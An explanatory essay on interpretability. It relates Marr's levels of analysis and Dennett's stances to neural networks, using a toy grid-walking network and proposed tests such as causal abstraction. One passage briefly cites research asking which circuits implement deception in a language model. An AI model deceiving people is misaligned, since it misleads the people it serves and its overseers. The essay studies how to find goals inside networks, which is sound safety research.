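# Intermediate levels of description between a neural network's mechanism and the agent it appears to be

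## What do Marr's levels and Dennett's stances describe in a neural network?

An intermediate level of description describes a trained neural network in terms that fall between its arithmetic and the agent it appears to be. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it and repeat every calculation, but people watching it work may find it easier to describe it as an agent. For example, a chess program plays as if it wanted to win, and a language model fixing software tries one thing after another as if it wanted the tests to pass. Both descriptions fit the same network, but it is hard to derive one from the other. People who work on AI safety care about this connection because they would like to learn what a network is aiming at from its internals as well as its past behavior.

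Most attempts to connect a neural network's mechanism with the agent it appears to be start from two schemes older than today's networks. These are Marr's three levels of analysis, from neuroscience, and Dennett's three stances, from philosophy.

### What a network consists of

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common choice of function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the neuron's output is

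a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

This output is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

Training sets the weights through an automatic procedure that runs the network on many examples, scores the results, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Programmers choose the network's layout, the examples and how to score the results, but not what any particular neuron ends up doing.

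Today's language models are mostly transformers, a kind of network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back in, so a list x becomes x + F(x), where F(x) is what the layer computed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the total after the last layer.

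### Three levels of analysis

Marr's levels grew out of disappointment with the study of single nerve cells. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists recording from such cells made striking discoveries. They found cells in the frog's retina, for instance, that respond best to a small, dark, moving disc, the sort of thing a frog snaps at. These results raised the hope that the brain could be understood cell by cell. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision, Marr (1982) recalls sharing that hope and losing it. Finding a "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, would establish that the cell exists. But it would not explain why the brain has such a cell or how other cells give rise to it, and it would not enable anyone to program a computer to do the same.

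Marr thought an account of the task itself was missing. He therefore proposed that fully understanding any information-processing device requires answering questions at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's computational level describes what a device computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr argues that these conditions determine that addition is the right operation, however the machine works inside.

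The level of representation and algorithm describes how the register adds. It might represent numbers in Arabic numerals and add them from the right, carrying whenever a column passes nine, or it might use binary. Each notation makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. For example, powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, and powers of two are easy to recognize in binary.

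The implementation level describes the physical form an algorithm takes. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) gives two ways a machine could represent digits, as positions on a ten-notch metal wheel or as electrical states in a logic circuit. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as either machine.

Marr's levels of analysis are easily confused with levels of organization. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, distinguish the two: levels of analysis are kinds of question, and levels of organization are sizes of part. A metal wheel is at a lower level of organization than the register that contains it, but one can still ask what the wheel computes, by what steps, and in what material. They also complain that commentators tend to drop the "why" from the computational level. In their example, a group of brainstem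 cells receives signals for how fast the eye is moving and produces signals for where the eye should be. The cells compute an integral because of a fact outside them, which is that the eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity. The operation in the brain thus mirrors a relation in the eye.

### Three stances

Dennett's scheme begins from the practical problem of how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move (*Intentional Systems*, 1971).

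Someone taking the physical stance predicts a chess computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, except when something has broken. For example, we don't need a theory of chess to predict what an unplugged computer will do.

From the design stance, one assumes that the machine's parts have functions and perform them. An opponent who knew the program could predict the move by following its instructions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) adds the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on springs or silicon. Design-stance predictions can be made at different levels of detail, where the smallest parts considered may be strategy-generators, multipliers and dividers, or transistors.

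Someone taking the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best satisfies those wants. A person playing a chess computer predicts its next move by looking for the best one available to it. In 1971 Dennett judged that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent had little to rely on except the intentional stance.

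Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds a way for it to fail at each step. A design-stance prediction assumes the system works as designed, so it fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction also assumes the design does what a rational agent would do, so it can fail even when every part works.

### One small network, described in six ways

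An invented example shows how the two schemes apply to a network. An agent moves around a grid of seven columns and seven rows with no walls inside it. The network receives four numbers, the column and row of the agent and the column and row of a target, and it has four neurons:

- right = ReLU(target column − agent column)
- left = ReLU(agent column − target column)
- up = ReLU(target row − agent row)
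- down = ReLU(agent row − target row)

The agent takes one step in the direction whose neuron has the highest activation, prefers a sideways step if there is a tie, and stays put when all four activations are zero. With the agent at column 2, row 5 and the target at column 6, row 4, the activations are 4, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent steps right. It reaches the target in five steps. Training would rarely produce weights this tidy, but they make the descriptions easy to compare.

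| Marr's level | The grid network | Dennett's stance | The grid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | It turns two positions into a step that brings them closer. Without walls, repeating such steps always reaches the target by a shortest route, so this is a suitable thing to compute. | Intentional | It knows where the target is and wants to get there, so it will step right. |
| Representation and algorithm | Column and row numbers represent the positions. The steps are: subtract, drop negative differences, pick the largest. | Design | One neuron's job is to register how far the target lies to the right; the other three cover the other directions. If all four work, the agent will step right. |
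| Implementation | A chip holds sixteen weights in memory and carries out the multiplications and additions. | Physical | Given the voltages in the chip and the laws of electronics, the signal for "right" will come out highest. |

The table's rows pair Dennett's intentional stance with Marr's computational level, the design stance with the algorithmic level, and the physical stance with the implementation level. This pairing is common and has some support in cognitive science. McClamrock matches Marr's levels with those of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whose top level corresponds to Marr's computational level and is also called "intentional".

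Marr's levels still match Dennett's stances only loosely, because the levels sort questions about a system and the stances are ways of predicting it. Kersten, West and Brook's *Leveling the Field* accordingly classes Marr's levels as a tool of inquiry. For example, an agent might be in column 2 and its target in column 6 of the same row, with a wall directly between them. The intentional stance predicts a detour, since an agent that wanted to reach the target and knew about the wall would go round it. This prediction is false, because the network has no input for walls and pushes against this one for ever. The computational description is still correct about what the network computes, and its "why" half helps explain why the network gets stuck, because the argument for that computation assumed a grid without walls.

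The levels and stances in the lower rows don't correspond any more closely. Design-stance predictions can go down as far as transistors, which Marr would count as implementation. Neural networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes. In the grid network, the weight that connects the target's column to the "right" neuron is both a term in the subtraction and one of the parts that carry it out. A forum post on AI explanations, *Making the "stance" explicit*, classes an account of which neurons fired as a physical-stance explanation, although the same neurons could run on quite different chips.

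### Where the goal is, and what to look for

To discuss a system's aims without presupposing that it has beliefs or desires, we use the term "goal-relevant structure" for whatever inside the system affects which outcomes it brings about when circumstances change.

Two changes to the grid network show what the definition counts as goal-relevant structure. Multiplying the activations of "left" and "right" by ten makes the agent complete all its sideways steps before any others. Its route may change, but it still stops on the target, so this change affects nothing that is goal-relevant to where the agent stops. Adding 2 to the sum inside the "right" neuron and subtracting 2 from the sum inside "left" makes the agent stop two columns to the right of the target, wherever the grid has room. Those two biases are therefore goal-relevant structure, and so are the weights that bring in the target's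 position.

The clause about circumstances matters because two networks can behave identically in training and differently elsewhere. If the target had stood in the top right corner throughout training, a network that ignored the target and always went to column 7, row 7 would have earned a perfect score. An observer could not tell it from the original until someone moved the target. Researchers have since run this test on real agents in grids and mazes. *Making the "stance" explicit* makes the related point that training an agent to collect reward does not by itself show that reward is the agent's goal, or that the agent has a goal at all.

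Even a full record of behaviour would not determine the mechanism that produced it. A third program could store the right step for each of the 2,401 combinations of agent and target position and look it up. It would match the subtracting network on every input, but moving its resting place two columns to the right would take several hundred changes to the table, while the subtracting network needs two. A description from the intentional stance does not capture this difference, and Dennett never meant it to. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, retells Dennett's story of a woman called Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's, while Sally gets from the same inputs to the same outputs by another kind of computation. The same beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well. In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*,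 Dennett accepts that belief and desire correspond to a real pattern in behaviour but leaves open, as a separate question, whether a similar pattern inside the brain produces it.

Marr's algorithmic question does distinguish the lookup table from the subtraction. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) accordingly urges researchers who study the insides of networks to use Marr's levels. But the question is easy to answer for a cash register because an engineer chose the digits and the carrying rule, so we know to look for them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some further way of interpreting a trained network, the question gets only a trivial answer: the representations are the lists of activations, and the algorithm is the whole calculation from input to output. That description fits every network, so it can't distinguish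 one from another.

The design stance seems more promising, since it deals in functional parts of any size. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) identifies two versions of it in Dennett's writing. The weaker requires only that a thing have parts with functions, while the stronger also requires that a designer intended them. A trained network can satisfy the weaker version, but someone has to find the parts. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) describes Dennett's early method, which was to work downwards as a programmer does. He divided a mind into evaluators, rememberers and overseers, then divided each of these into simpler workers until the jobs were simple enough for a machine. A programmer can work this way because the flow chart is drawn up before the program is written.

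A neural network is trained without a flow chart, so its parts may not be separate. In a paper on reverse engineering, quoted at length in Hunt's *Dennett* (2001), Dennett notes that engineers isolate subsystems so that each has one function, whereas natural selection has no foresight and often produces parts with several. Training is similar because it improves a score without following a plan for the parts. Gessell and De Brigard add that dividing the mind from the top down may not give the same parts as working up from neurons.

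Neither Marr nor Dennett says what units to look for between the single neuron and the whole agent in a system that nobody designed part by part. Researchers have proposed several candidates, including recurring internal units and the connections between them, the shapes activations form, the history of training, and the characters a language model presents. Is any of these a level of description in its own right? And does finding the goals inside a network require such a level, or only a finer use of Marr's questions and Dennett's stances?

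## Can the existing levels be applied more finely instead of adding new ones?

Researchers who use Marr's levels to organize findings about networks disagree about which level the findings belong to. They disagree, for example, about circuits, sparse autoencoders and representational geometry, all of which they often study. A circuit is a set of components, with the weighted connections between them, that together perform a task. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Representational geometry is the pattern of distances and shapes that activations form for different inputs.

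A table in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* puts all three at the implementation level. A figure in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) puts geometry at the algorithmic level and circuits at the implementation level, and the paper's text counts sparse autoencoders as algorithmic too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* treats sparse autoencoders as a way of finding representations and circuits as a way of finding algorithms, so both belong to Marr's algorithmic level.

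| | *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* | He and colleagues | *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Implementation | Implementation | Algorithm |
| Sparse autoencoders | Implementation | Representation and algorithm | Representation |
| Representational geometry | Implementation | Representation and algorithm | No separate place |

Part of the disagreement comes from sorting research into levels by method. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* places methods from cognitive psychology, which infer representations from behavior, at the algorithmic level and methods from neuroscience at the implementation level. When researchers asked a language model how similar various musical pitches were, its answers fitted a helix, with notes an octave apart lying close together. Other researchers looked at activations and found circular representations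 of things that come in cycles. The first finding counts as algorithmic and the second as implementation, although both are about how a model represents something that repeats.

A single study can also answer more than one of Marr's questions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* describes a circuit that helps a language model continue the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The circuit finds the earlier "Durs", checks what came after it, and predicts "ley" again. Those steps are an algorithm, and a list of the attention heads involved (the components of a transformer that move information between tokens) describes its implementation.

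The boundary between the computational and algorithmic levels can also move. He and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that rely on texture more than shape, and so misclassify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. One researcher might say that these networks and human vision share the task of recognizing objects but use different algorithms. Another might say that the networks have a different task, recognizing objects by texture. He and colleagues think either division can be justified. They also suggest that artificial networks may blur the line between algorithm and implementation more than brains do, because a brain's complicated biology offers many ways to carry out one algorithm, while artificial neurons are simple.

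Findings that don't fit any particular level might call for another one. Several people reached that conclusion about the mind long before language models existed.

### Levels that others put between Marr's

Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, proposed a "level 1.5" between the computational level and the algorithmic one. It describes what information a process draws on, without specifying the algorithm that uses it. This could help with the grid network, where a full description of the algorithm separates the subtracting network from the lookup table, but also separates two programs that differ only in whether they subtract in decimal or binary. Level 1.5 groups the two subtracting programs together because both draw on the order of the columns and rows, while the lookup table draws on 2,401 separate facts.

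Peacocke mainly used the level in linguistics. Many different grammars can generate the same sentences, so a grammar that is true of a speaker must do more than specify which sentences are acceptable. Peacocke proposes that it specifies the information the speaker draws on, though not how the speaker processes a sentence from one moment to the next. Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* takes a similar view of competence models, which describe the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. Such a model can specify far more than the function to be computed and still leave the algorithm open, because it describes what a whole class of algorithms has in common.

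Whether Peacocke's level 1.5 is new depends partly on whether Marr's computational level is read as including the "why", which Bechtel and Shagrir complain that commentators drop. For the cash register, that "why" was what shoppers expect of a bill. Those expectations are facts about the shop, and a register that looked up every total in a huge table would meet them as well as one that added. So level 1.5 seems to add something even to the fuller reading of Marr.

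The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued for a subsymbolic level in 1988. Most theories of thinking at the time described programs that manipulated symbols, roughly one per concept. Smolensky held that the units of a neural network usually stand for something finer. In one of his examples, coffee might be a pattern across units for hot liquid, brown color and a burnt smell, and the pattern would differ somewhat between coffee in a cup and coffee in a can. Precise laws would hold for the units, and rules about whole concepts would only approximate those laws, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Marr's scheme, as people were using it, had no obvious place for such laws, because the algorithmic level was for rules about concepts and the implementation level was for nerve cells.

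McClamrock recounts a 1985 argument about the same point. The psychologist Donald Broadbent insisted that ordinary psychological theories were the algorithmic ones, which made the network models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart mere implementation. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their networks were at the algorithmic level and competed directly with Broadbent's theories. Both sides assumed that there was only one algorithmic level. The question of where to put circuits has much the same form today.

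In 2015 Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman proposed a level between the computational and the algorithmic for a different reason. They wanted to explain why people fall short of ideal reasoning in regular ways. A computational description gives the ideal answer and ignores what it costs to reach. An algorithmic description gives the steps people take without explaining why they take those steps when better ones exist. The new level describes the best algorithm for a reasoner with limited time and memory, which is the algorithm A with the highest value of

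expected worth of A's answers − cost of running A

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and each look at the evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. A person who goes with the majority of three looks will be right 78% of the time, and one who uses five looks will be right 84% of the time. If each look takes 0.05 off the score, one look is best, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.63 for three and 0.59 for five. If each look takes off only 0.01, five looks average 0.79 and one look averages 0.69. Someone who seems hasty compared with an ideal reasoner may therefore be using their time well.

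*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes this approach, now known as resource-rational analysis, as applying the computational level's search for an optimal solution to algorithms. For example, researchers can use it to ask how many extra tokens a language model should produce before it answers. The approach therefore seems to extend Marr's existing question of why a system does what it does from the task to the algorithm, rather than add a new level.

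### Two shifts that Marr's levels combine

These additions share little besides their position between Marr's levels. Smolensky adds a level of smaller units, Peacocke adds one of information, and the 2015 proposal adds one of reasons for preferring one algorithm to another. According to McClamrock, Marr's scheme already contained this kind of mixture, because moving from one level to the next changes two things at once.

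One way to change a description is to change its grain, meaning the size of the parts it describes. In the programming language Lisp, a single instruction fetches the first item on a list, and the computer carries it out through several smaller processor instructions. Describing those smaller instructions uses a finer grain.

The other change is between a part's local properties and its function in context. McClamrock's example is the air valve in a carburetor, which is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, even if the valve itself is identical. Similarly, a processor running a program might store a number in memory once to set the carry digit from an addition and again to add a letter to a line of text.

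Moving from Marr's computational level to the algorithmic level makes the description finer and also changes what it describes. Addition breaks into smaller steps, such as adding a column and carrying a digit. The description shifts from numbers to the numerals that represent them, so it covers the symbols themselves rather than what they do for the shopper. Moving from algorithm to implementation makes both changes again. The basic steps break into smaller ones, and the description shifts from symbols to physical parts.

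McClamrock uses machine code and assembly language to show that a description can begin to identify parts by their function without changing the size of the parts. Machine code is the numbers that a processor runs, and assembly language replaces them, almost one for one, with short names for what each is doing. The same number may be a command at one point in a program and a piece of data at another. On the Z80, a processor in many early home computers, the numbers 62, 62 make the processor load the number 62 into its main register. The first 62 is the command, and the second is the number to load. The assembly version, "LD A,62", makes these functions clear but divides the program into parts of the same size.

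Once the two changes are separate, it is no longer obvious what Marr's three levels are levels of. If they were levels of organization, saying there are three would be a factual claim that minds have only one grain at which an algorithm runs, and McClamrock sees no reason to believe it. Computers can run one simulated machine inside another, with an algorithm at each grain. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon argued that evolution should also tend to produce nested systems. Marr's levels also aren't just steps from function to local properties, since an algorithm has finer parts than the task it performs.

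McClamrock concludes that the number of algorithmic levels of organization in a system is an empirical matter, and that there might be none or a great many. On this view, Marr's scheme reduces to three kinds of question that one can ask at each level: what the parts and steps are, what they contribute to the working of the whole, and what carries out the steps that the description treats as basic.

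McClamrock argues that the two changes, each of which can go up or down, call for fewer than four questions beyond the one about the steps themselves. An algorithm already describes its symbols by their local form, so someone moving down a level has no context left to strip away before breaking the steps into smaller ones. Someone moving up has to know what the parts do for the whole before they can tell which parts to group together.

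Suppose the grid network is part of a larger agent. A program picks the nearest coin on the grid and gives the network the coin's position as a target. When the agent arrives, it picks up the coin and the program chooses another.

| Level of organization | What are the steps? | What do they contribute? | What carries out the basic steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin collector | Pick the nearest coin, walk to it, repeat | They gather the coins | The grid network does the walking |
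| Grid network | Subtract, drop negative differences, pick the largest | They bring the agent to the chosen coin | Arithmetic on the chip does the subtracting |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract binary digits and carry | They supply the differences that the network compares | Logic gates handle the digits |

The grid network appears in this table both as an algorithm and as the implementation of a step in a larger algorithm. Circuits can also be classified both ways. He et al. ask which circuits implement deception in a language model, and a circuit is implementation relative to a large-scale algorithm for deceiving someone. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* asks what algorithm a circuit performs. The two classifications are compatible, and reconciling them doesn't require a new level. It would be enough to say what something implements when classifying it as implementation.

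The level of organization also matters to someone looking for goals. If we change the top program so that it picks stones, the agent will gather stones. If we leave that program alone and shift the biases of "right" and "left" as before, the agent will stop two columns to the right of each coin. Both changes affect the outcome, so both involve goal-relevant structure. But someone who studied only the grid network would find structure that steers toward a target and nothing about coins.

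### Stacks of mechanisms and of agents

In 1987 William Lycan made a related complaint about "two-levelism", his term for the idea that explanations of the mind come in just two levels, cognitive and neural. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a blog post by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, extends the complaint to Marr. It argues that adding a computational level on top doesn't help, because Marr still left only two levels for everything that happens inside. Brains contain systems made of areas, which contain networks made of neurons, and computers contain processors made of smaller units, which contain circuits made of logic gates.

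The post differs from McClamrock about where Marr's questions apply. One can ask what a part computes, and by what algorithm, at every level of a computer. For a brain, one can still ask at every level what a part does and what implements it, but Piccinini doesn't assume that the answer will always be a computation. That caution seems less necessary for artificial networks, since they run on computers. It may still apply to a particular group of neurons in them, because although every group performs some arithmetic, it may not have an algorithm worth describing apart from that arithmetic.

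Basileios Kroustallis defends Marr in a comment on the post. He writes that Marr was happy to distinguish neurons from larger brain areas and insisted only that an independent account of the computation was also essential. If that is right, McClamrock's proposal clarifies Marr more than it corrects him.

Dennett's method of dividing a mind into ever simpler workers also extends the intentional stance. Each worker is less capable than the whole it belongs to, so the explanation doesn't just put another intelligent agent inside the head. One can take the intentional stance toward the workers at every stage except the last. In the coin example, we can describe the whole agent as wanting coins and knowing where they are, and its walking part as wanting only to reach a target, with no beliefs about coins. A neuron inside the walking part can hardly be said to want anything, so the design stance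 is enough for it.

Lycan used this kind of breakdown to build a hierarchy of levels, with psychological entities at the top and neurobiological ones further down. In *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, Johnson (2009) finds problems with using a single hierarchy and proposes a two-dimensional model instead, with levels of organization on one dimension and levels of explanation on the other. McClamrock similarly separates grain from kind of question. Dennett's account of workers also fits Johnson's model, since it applies one kind of explanation at many sizes.

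### Does the scheme reach the whole agent?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has doubted that Marr's levels work at the top of such a stack. *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?* (Jurjako, 2025) sets out his argument. Early vision, which Marr studied, has a narrow task and uses a limited range of information, so one can say exactly what it is supposed to compute. General reasoning, however, can use information from anywhere for almost any purpose. Even if Marr's questions work for some forms of reasoning, Bermúdez thinks it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define the mind's overall task precisely enough to yield an algorithm.

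Jurjako answers the worry about reasoning with an everyday example. A person who sees sunshine and hears rain may conclude that it is both sunny and raining. This reasoning combines information from different senses, but we can still describe it as taking in some representations and producing others. We can also ask whether it follows the rules of probability or some form of logic, and where in the brain it takes place.

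For the mind as a whole, Jurjako turns to active inference, a theory that gives the mind a single function. According to the theory, organisms survive by avoiding conditions that are improbable for creatures like them. For a fish, being out of water is such a condition. The improbability of a sensory input s is called its surprisal and equals −log P(s). This is often too hard to compute, so organisms reduce another quantity, the free energy, which is never smaller than the surprisal:

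F = D[Q(h) ‖ P(h | s)] − log P(s)

Here h is a hypothesis about what caused the input s. Q(h) is the probability the organism gives to h, and P(h | s) is the probability that perfect reasoning would give it. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and it can't be negative. The theory treats perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy. A person who expects to see a glass on the table, but doesn't, can change the expectation or put a glass there.

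All of Marr's questions now apply to a whole organism. Its computational task is to minimize free energy, particular probabilistic models provide the algorithms, and groups of neurons implement them. Jurjako acknowledges that active inference may prove inadequate as a theory of the brain. To show that the mind as a whole can have a definite function, the argument needs only a serious theory that gives it one.

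That answers Bermúdez's claim that it can't be done, but it is less useful for identifying a particular agent's goals. The principle is meant to cover every self-organizing system, so it can't distinguish an agent that collects coins from one that collects stones. That difference appears elsewhere in the theory, which represents an organism's preferred outcomes as outcomes it expects to observe. Some critics worry that this leaves out desire. Jurjako replies that the equations can capture the role of desire without using the word. If so, those expected outcomes are goal-relevant structure, and we still have to find out what they are for each agent.

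Language models at least offer a definite place to start, because developers choose what to train them on. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports a study by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, which probably appears less often in writing. The researchers had predicted this strange weakness from the whole model's training task, without looking inside the model. But a network doesn't necessarily end up doing the task it was trained on, as the image classifiers that learned about texture show. Bermúdez's question about the task of the whole therefore remains open for any network whose behavior goes beyond what its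 developers specified.

### Are three questions still too many, or the wrong ones?

In 2024 the neuroscientists Jonathan Pillow and Máté Lengyel published opposing articles in *The Journal of Physiology* on whether Marr's levels are a useful framework. Lengyel defended them. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) recommended Lengyel's article to newcomers but argued that the levels had proved less useful than people hoped.

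Pillow complains that the levels don't sort research cleanly. Neuroscientists often model the brain with recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, and Pillow thinks this work could plausibly fit any of the three levels. There are also many rival lists of levels. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio listed four in 1976, Poggio later listed seven, and others have argued that neural systems need only two.

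McClamrock's version of the scheme handles this complaint fairly well. There is no reason to expect a thing, such as a recurrent network, to belong to only one kind of question. Poggio's longer list included learning and evolution along with circuits and components, so it mixed questions about a system's history with sizes of its parts. Lists that mix categories in this way will naturally differ in length.

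McClamrock's argument is a weaker answer to Pillow's complaint about where research should begin. Marr favored starting with the computational level. Pillow grants that this worked for locating sounds, where Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm in 1948, long before anyone had evidence of the nerve circuits for it. But it worked badly for recognizing objects, where networks trained on large amounts of data outperformed the methods that Marr and others had designed. And neuroscientists found grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, without a computational theory to predict them.

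McClamrock shares some of Marr's preference. He writes that someone who thought the heart was for making noise would study the resonance of its chambers and miss what mattered. That is a good reason to ask about function, but it doesn't show that the answer has to come first. With trained networks it often can't, because nobody assigned functions to the parts. The three questions are still useful if researchers take them in whatever order the evidence allows.

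Pillow also doubts that algorithm and implementation can be separated in a brain. Engineers keep them apart in a digital computer so that the same sorting program can run on different machines. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who says that if the connections are the computation, then Marr was wrong to treat algorithm and implementation as different problems. This is a harder problem for McClamrock, because describing an algorithm at some level of organization requires ignoring most of what happens below it. Ordinary training of a neural network doesn't ensure that this is possible.

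The parts may not form neatly separated levels. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a 2026 paper on how brains store memories, suggests that circuits and networks in the brain are simplified models of overlapping structures that span parts of several sizes. If artificial networks are similar, researchers may find a circuit without finding a level of organization it belongs to.

### What the finer reading requires of a new level

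If McClamrock's reply is right, a system can have as many algorithmic levels of organization as its structure supports, so a proposed level can't be rejected just because it isn't one of the three Marr listed.

But it also becomes too easy to name a new grain. A layer of 100 neurons contains 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible groups. Nearly all of them are larger than a neuron and smaller than the network, but almost none of them will help anyone understand the network.

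McClamrock describes two ways that an explanation at a given grain can fail. The explanation may idealize the parts too much, so that the system doesn't behave as described. We can treat a device as an adder if it makes mistakes only with numbers too large to matter, but not if it makes them with every number above 7. An explanation may also miss important patterns that a coarser description would capture, or obscure them with detail. Anyone who proposes features or circuits as a level has to show that these units avoid both failures.

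A proposed level that isn't defined by grain has to address a question that Marr's levels leave out. It is hard to argue that resource-rational analysis does this, since asking why a system uses a certain algorithm is a natural extension of asking why it performs a certain task. The case for Level 1.5 is stronger, because two systems can perform the same task for the same reason and still draw on different information. A network's training history isn't a matter of grain either, so it would have to meet the same requirement.

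## How can a description be tested for being a level of its own?

There are so many ways to group the neurons in a network that an intermediate size and a plausible name aren't enough to make a new level. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that researchers often choose the grain of their descriptions arbitrarily, for instance by copying earlier studies. Philosophers of science and people who study the insides of networks offer better grounds for choosing, which come down to three tests:

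- Prediction test: the description predicts new cases at lower cost than the details beneath it.
- Intervention test: changes made in the description's own terms have the effects it predicts.
- Detail test: the description leaves out lower-level detail without losing accuracy.

### Predicting more for less

The prediction test comes from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), which holds that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every item. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbors on turns on or stays on, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off or stays off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid by one cell every four ticks.

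Anyone who knows about gliders can predict that one in open space will be 100 cells further along its diagonal after 400 ticks. Working this out cell by cell on a grid 200 cells square would take 16 million updates. The quick prediction fails if the glider hits something, but Dennett thought some error was often worth accepting to avoid so much work. He argued that beliefs and desires are real in the same sense, as patterns that let us predict behavior with little work.

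The savings are less obvious for a neural network, because running it on one more input is usually easy. A description is more valuable when it covers a whole class of inputs, or situations nobody wants to try out.

The prediction test also can't separate the subtracting grid network from the lookup table, because "it subtracts, then compares" predicts both equally well.

### Changing things in the description's own terms

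The philosopher James Woodward holds that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Carl Craver uses a similar idea to say what belongs to a mechanism. Roughly, something is a component if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes it. Components can have mechanisms of their own. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a brain cell's firing, which depends on ion channels opening and closing.

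An intervention can distinguish the grid network from the lookup table. At the start of the earlier five-step trip, "right" has an activation of 4 and "down" has an activation of 1, so the agent steps right. Suppose we overwrite "right" with 0, its activation from a run in which the target was in the agent's column. If "right" holds the horizontal distance to the target, the agent should now step down, and it does. The lookup table has no obvious place that holds this distance, so we can't make the same change there.

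A description can also be accurate and still have variables that nobody can change separately. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a 100 by 100 square of black or white pixels, described by the number of black pixels in its upper half and the number in its left half. The upper left quarter belongs to both halves, so fixing the pixels of the upper half also restricts the count for the left half. A single count for the two halves taken together avoids this problem.

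### Leaving out the right details

A complete list of a network's weights and activations would pass the intervention test perfectly, so that test alone would always favor the most detailed description. An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows why more detail isn't always better. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. Saying that it pecked because the thing was scarlet would be true but misleading, since it would have pecked at crimson too. Saying that it pecked because the thing had a color would be too broad, since it would have ignored blue. "Red" includes only the detail that affects whether the pigeon pecks.

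We can test a description of a network by swapping two internal states that the description treats as the same. In the grid network, a target in column 6 and an agent in column 2 give the same horizontal activations as a target in column 7 and an agent in column 3. Swapping those activations between the two runs changes nothing, so a description can give only the difference between the columns without losing accuracy.

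### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns the intervention and detail tests into a measurement. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms trained networks use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z.

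The test begins with a high-level model, which is a guess at the algorithm. Here the model computes s = x + y and then outputs s + z. The test also needs an alignment map, which states where in the network each variable is represented and which activations stand for which values. Suppose the map places s at location L in one of the network's layers.

They then test the map with an interchange intervention:

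1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations at L.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activations at L with the saved ones.
3. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction when s is changed in the same way.

The network would normally output 6 for the base input. When s is copied from the source, the high-level model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the intervention counts as a match.

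The intervention also tests for unwanted detail. The activations at L may carry some trace of z, in which case the researchers copied a trace of the 6 along with the 9. If the answer is still 12, that trace makes no difference here and the high-level model can leave it out.

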